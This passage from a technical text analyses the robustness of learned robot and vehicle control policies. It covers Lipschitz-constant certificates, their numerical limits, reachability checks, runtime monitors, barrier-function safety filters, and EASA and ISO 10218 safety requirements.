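Here γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max. L_r bounds how fast the reward changes with the state and action, and L_P does the same for the next-state probabilities.

The formula bounds the loss from one wrong action, then assumes a wrong action at every step. An action shift of Le changes the immediate reward by at most L_r Le. It also changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L_P Le. Since no state has a value above R_max/(1 − γ), this change reduces future reward by at most γ L_P Le R_max/(1 − γ). The loss from one wrong action is therefore at most the sum of these two terms. Summing that bound over all steps, with later steps discounted, multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ).

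To control L, Wu and colleagues use weight normalisation. Each layer replaces its weight matrix W with

Ŵ = W · softplus(c)/‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and c is a number that training adjusts. The function softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ), in which e is the usual mathematical constant, is always positive. For example, if the rows of W are [1 −2] and [0.5 0.5], then ‖W‖ = 3. If softplus(c) = 1.5, the layer halves every weight. No output of the layer can then change by more than 1.5 times the largest change in any input.

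The product of the softplus values bounds the sensitivity of the whole network. The penalty described earlier may leave this product slightly above the target, but the proof still holds because the designer can use the product's final value as L. For policies with several motors, the theorem multiplies the bound by the number of motors to cover the length of the whole action vector.

Wu and colleagues trained expert policies by reinforcement learning, recorded 100 runs of each and used the recordings to clone the policies. They then tested the clones with random errors and two kinds of attack. The table gives average rewards, with the target for L in brackets. The worst case is the lowest of the three averages under random errors or attack.

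| Task and policy | No error | Random error | Worst case | Le |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, plain cloning | 3,340 | 2,087 | 889 | – |
| Hopper, Lipschitz (50) | 3,330 | 2,647 | 1,094 | 1.5 |
| Walker, plain cloning | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | – |
| Walker, Lipschitz (30) | 4,370 | 4,368 | 2,268 | 0.9 |
| Humanoid, plain cloning | 5,399 | 5,244 | 2,348 | – |
| Humanoid, Lipschitz (5) | 5,313 | 5,313 | 3,548 | 0.15 |
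| Cart and pole, plain cloning | 483 | 480 | 186 | – |
| Cart and pole, Lipschitz (10) | 473 | 474 | 207 | 1.0 |

The Lipschitz policies did better in the worst case on all four tasks and lost at most 2 per cent of the reward when there were no errors. The gains on Hopper and the cart were modest, and rewards varied widely between episodes. A penalty on the largest change in action, similar to Zhang and colleagues', did about as well as plain cloning in the worst case. Very tight targets reduced performance when there were no errors, and very loose ones had no effect.

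### Putting numbers in the certificate

The experiments support the method, but the certificate does not guarantee these results. Take a discount of 0.99, a common choice, and set R_max, L_r and L_P to 1. Then

α = 100 × (1 + 99) = 10,000.

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 100. The bound is informative only if 10,000 × Le is below 100, which requires Le below 0.01. Every value of Le in the table is at least 15 times that limit. With errors of 0.03, the policy would need a Lipschitz constant below one-third to meet it.

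With these unit constants, α is 1/(1 − γ)² and the largest return is 1/(1 − γ), so the condition becomes Le < 1 − γ. Lowering the discount γ to 0.9 relaxes the limit on Le to 0.1, but the policy then plans only about ten steps ahead, which is a tenth of a second for a controller that runs 100 times a second.

A deeper problem is that a finite L_P may not exist. The theorem measures the difference between two probability distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose a deterministic plant ends up at exactly 1.000 metres after one action and 1.001 metres after another. Each outcome is certain, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the two positions are only a millimetre apart. Because even the smallest change in action can produce a distance of 1, no finite L_P exists for such a plant, and the certificate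 does not apply. Simulators of walking robots normally use deterministic physics.

The certificate also limits only the loss of reward, which doesn't guarantee safety. If a collision lowers the reward by 5 points out of 100, a policy guaranteed to lose at most 10 points can still collide. The certificate compares the policy with its own performance without errors, so it doesn't measure how well the policy copied the expert.

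The bound is loose because it assumes that one wrong action can lose all future reward and that the plant never recovers. A stable closed loop does recover, but proving this requires a model of the plant.

### From a shifted action to a shifted plant

Al Makdah and colleagues bound the plant's deviation under the assumption that the expert stabilises it. For a policy that copies the expert exactly, the deviation after t steps is at most

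b(1 + ℓ + ℓ² + … + ℓᵗ⁻¹) Le,

where b is the largest change in the plant's next state per unit change in action, and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop under the expert. The factor in front of Le is the g of the third premise. If b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, g never exceeds 2. If ℓ = 1.1, g reaches about 1,164 after 50 steps. The same policy bound L can therefore permit a tiny deviation or a huge one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an attacker's disturbances compound along a trajectory in reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning.

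The value of g is accurate only if the plant model is. On the 1.2 plant with k = 0.7, g is 2 if the policy acts on the current reading. It rises to about 5.9 if the reading is one step old, and if the reading is two steps old, the loop is unstable and no finite g exists. The policy and its Lipschitz constant are the same in all three cases. An engineer who left a small delay out of the model would therefore get a valid proof that does not apply to the real machine. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, delaying the actions reduced success to an average of 48 per cent of each model's normal level. *RobustVLA* (2025) also reports large failures from small action errors caused by delays and poor motor calibration.

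In another example, Cui and colleagues rotated the frame of reference in which the arm executed its commands, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm is wrong. The camera images were correct, so there was no sensor error to bound. Extra training on altered images raised one model's success with a turned camera from 70 to 87 per cent, but did not help with rotated commands, where success was 67 per cent without the training and 66 per cent with it. X-VLA, a model that outputs target positions, kept almost all of its normal success when the commands were rotated. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting its remaining error, while errors in relative movements can add up.

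Contact breaks the premise in a different way, because the final deviation is no longer proportional to the initial error. If a hole has 1 millimetre of clearance, a peg that arrives 0.9 millimetres off centre drops in, while one that arrives 1.1 millimetres off centre stops on the rim. The 0.2 millimetre difference on arrival leaves the pegs centimetres apart in their final positions. A designer can still bound the deviation during the approach to the hole and treat the two outcomes as separate cases, each of which must be safe.

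### A smooth path into a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall and its policy always steers straight ahead. The policy's Lipschitz constant is zero, so sensor errors cannot affect it, and every run ends in the same collision. The first three premises hold, but they imply only that the plant stays close to its intended path, not that the path is safe. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, the car's planned path led towards the pedestrian.

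The fourth premise therefore needs separate evidence, and a larger margin can improve safety more than extra smoothing. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulations, cars had to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. Policies trained with a method that produced slower driving had no violations under attacks of up to 0.1. Under attacks of up to 0.2, they had 29 to 68 unsafe steps per episode, while the ordinary policy had 257. Without an attack, their return was 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary policy.

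Smoothness can help with this premise indirectly, by letting each test cover nearby starting states as well. Suppose that two trajectories of the closed loop never move further apart than they started. If test runs start every 10 centimetres along a line, every possible start is within 5 centimetres of a tested one. The margin of a run from any start is then at most 5 centimetres smaller than that of the nearest test. Without a limit on how far trajectories can separate, a safe test run does not guarantee that runs from nearby starts are safe. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 test values for each variable, two variables need 400 runs and six need 64 million.

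### Reachability checks

A reachability check replaces the single number g with a calculation of every state the plant could enter. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the actions the policy could take there, allows for sensor errors, and computes a set that must contain the next state. It then repeats this for each later step. If none of the sets includes a hazardous state, the plant is safe for as many steps as the check covers.

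For the 1.2 plant with k = 0.7 and errors of up to 0.1, a state that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.57 and 0.57 after one step and between −0.355 and 0.355 after two. The range shrinks towards ±0.14, the same limit as before. Unlike a single deviation bound, the check also covers the undisturbed path, so it deals with the third and fourth premises together.

A careless calculation makes the sets too large. Suppose the state is between 1 and 2, with no sensor error, so the action is between −1.4 and −0.7. If the program combines these ranges as if they were unrelated, it pairs the smallest state with the strongest action and computes a next state between −0.2 and 1.7. The true range is 0.5 to 1. Each further step multiplies the width of the computed range by 1.9, so after ten steps it is about 600 times as wide as the starting range, while the width of the true range is close to zero.

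Programs reduce this error by tracking how the action depends on the state and by splitting large sets into smaller ones. A flatter policy also reduces the error. With k = 0.3, a calculation that ignores how the action depends on the state multiplies the width by 1.5 instead of 1.9. As with the Lyapunov certificates, the result applies only to the plant model used in the calculation.

### Runtime monitors

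A monitor checks the guarantee's premises while the machine runs. Suppose the 1.2 plant gives a reading of 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1, and the policy responds with −0.7. The true state is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the next state is between 0.38 and 0.62 and the next reading must be between 0.28 and 0.72. Any other reading means the sensor error exceeds its bound or the plant model is wrong.

The monitor catches sudden faults but can miss a constant offset. If the sensor always reads b too high, the next reading differs from the expected one by only 0.2b. The monitor therefore raises no alarm until b exceeds 1.1, 11 times the assumed error. An offset of that size moves the plant's resting point by 1.54. Comparing a longer series of readings with the model catches smaller offsets, if the model is accurate.

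An alarm is useful only if the machine has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a drone falls if it stops its motors.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any action that would lead to danger. One common type uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter requires that

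dh/dt ≥ −ch,

where c is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so a plant that starts in the safe region stays there.

For example, suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall and its action is its forward speed v. With d as the distance to the wall, h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −v. If c = 2, the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.5), so the robot may drive at up to 3 metres a second when it is 2 metres away and up to 1 when it is 1 metre away. If the policy outputs a speed of 2 metres a second at 1 metre, the filter reduces it to 1, but it would leave a speed of 0.4 unchanged.

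The filter works however steep the policy is, and it addresses the fourth premise directly. But it needs its own error bound. If the distance reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the filter must use the worst case and allow only 0.8 metres a second at a reading of 1 metre. If the camera does not detect the wall, the filter does not act.

Limited actuators make the filter harder to design. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so the filter must act at least 10 metres before the edge. The car's action also affects the distance only indirectly, by changing the acceleration, which then changes the speed. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses an extended barrier condition for such indirect effects.

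Xiao and colleagues also move the filter inside a neural ODE, a network whose output follows a differential equation, as in the liquid networks described earlier. They translate a condition on the output into a condition on some of the network's weights or inputs, and solve a small optimisation problem while the network runs to keep that condition satisfied. They applied the method to tasks including collision avoidance for autonomous vehicles. The proof covers only the specified condition, so the designer still has to identify every relevant hazard and include it.

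### What aviation and robot rules ask for

Aviation regulators are developing rules for evidence about trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or collaborate with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the amount of evidence depends on how much authority the AI has and how much it could affect safety.

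In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says the developer must show that the system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions for which it is intended. The evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring, control of data quality and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. This evidence covers much more than a limit on the policy's slope. Declaring the domain makes the assumptions about sensor errors explicit, monitoring can reveal when those assumptions fail, and the safety assessment connects the model's errors to their effects on the aircraft.

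EASA has also studied whether mathematical proofs can supply part of the evidence. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace used formal methods to check properties, including stability and robustness, of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. They concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. A separate EASA research project, launched in 2022, focused mainly on robustness, representative data and guarantees of performance on new data. Its test cases included collision avoidance for drones.

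Industrial robots instead rely mainly on protective functions around the controller. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for these robots, was last revised in 2025 and now includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods is to monitor the distance between the robot and any person nearby. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot must therefore begin to stop at a distance of at least 0.8 metres plus the distance the robot itself travels, an allowance for sensor error and a safety margin. This calculation does not depend on how smooth the robot's policy is.
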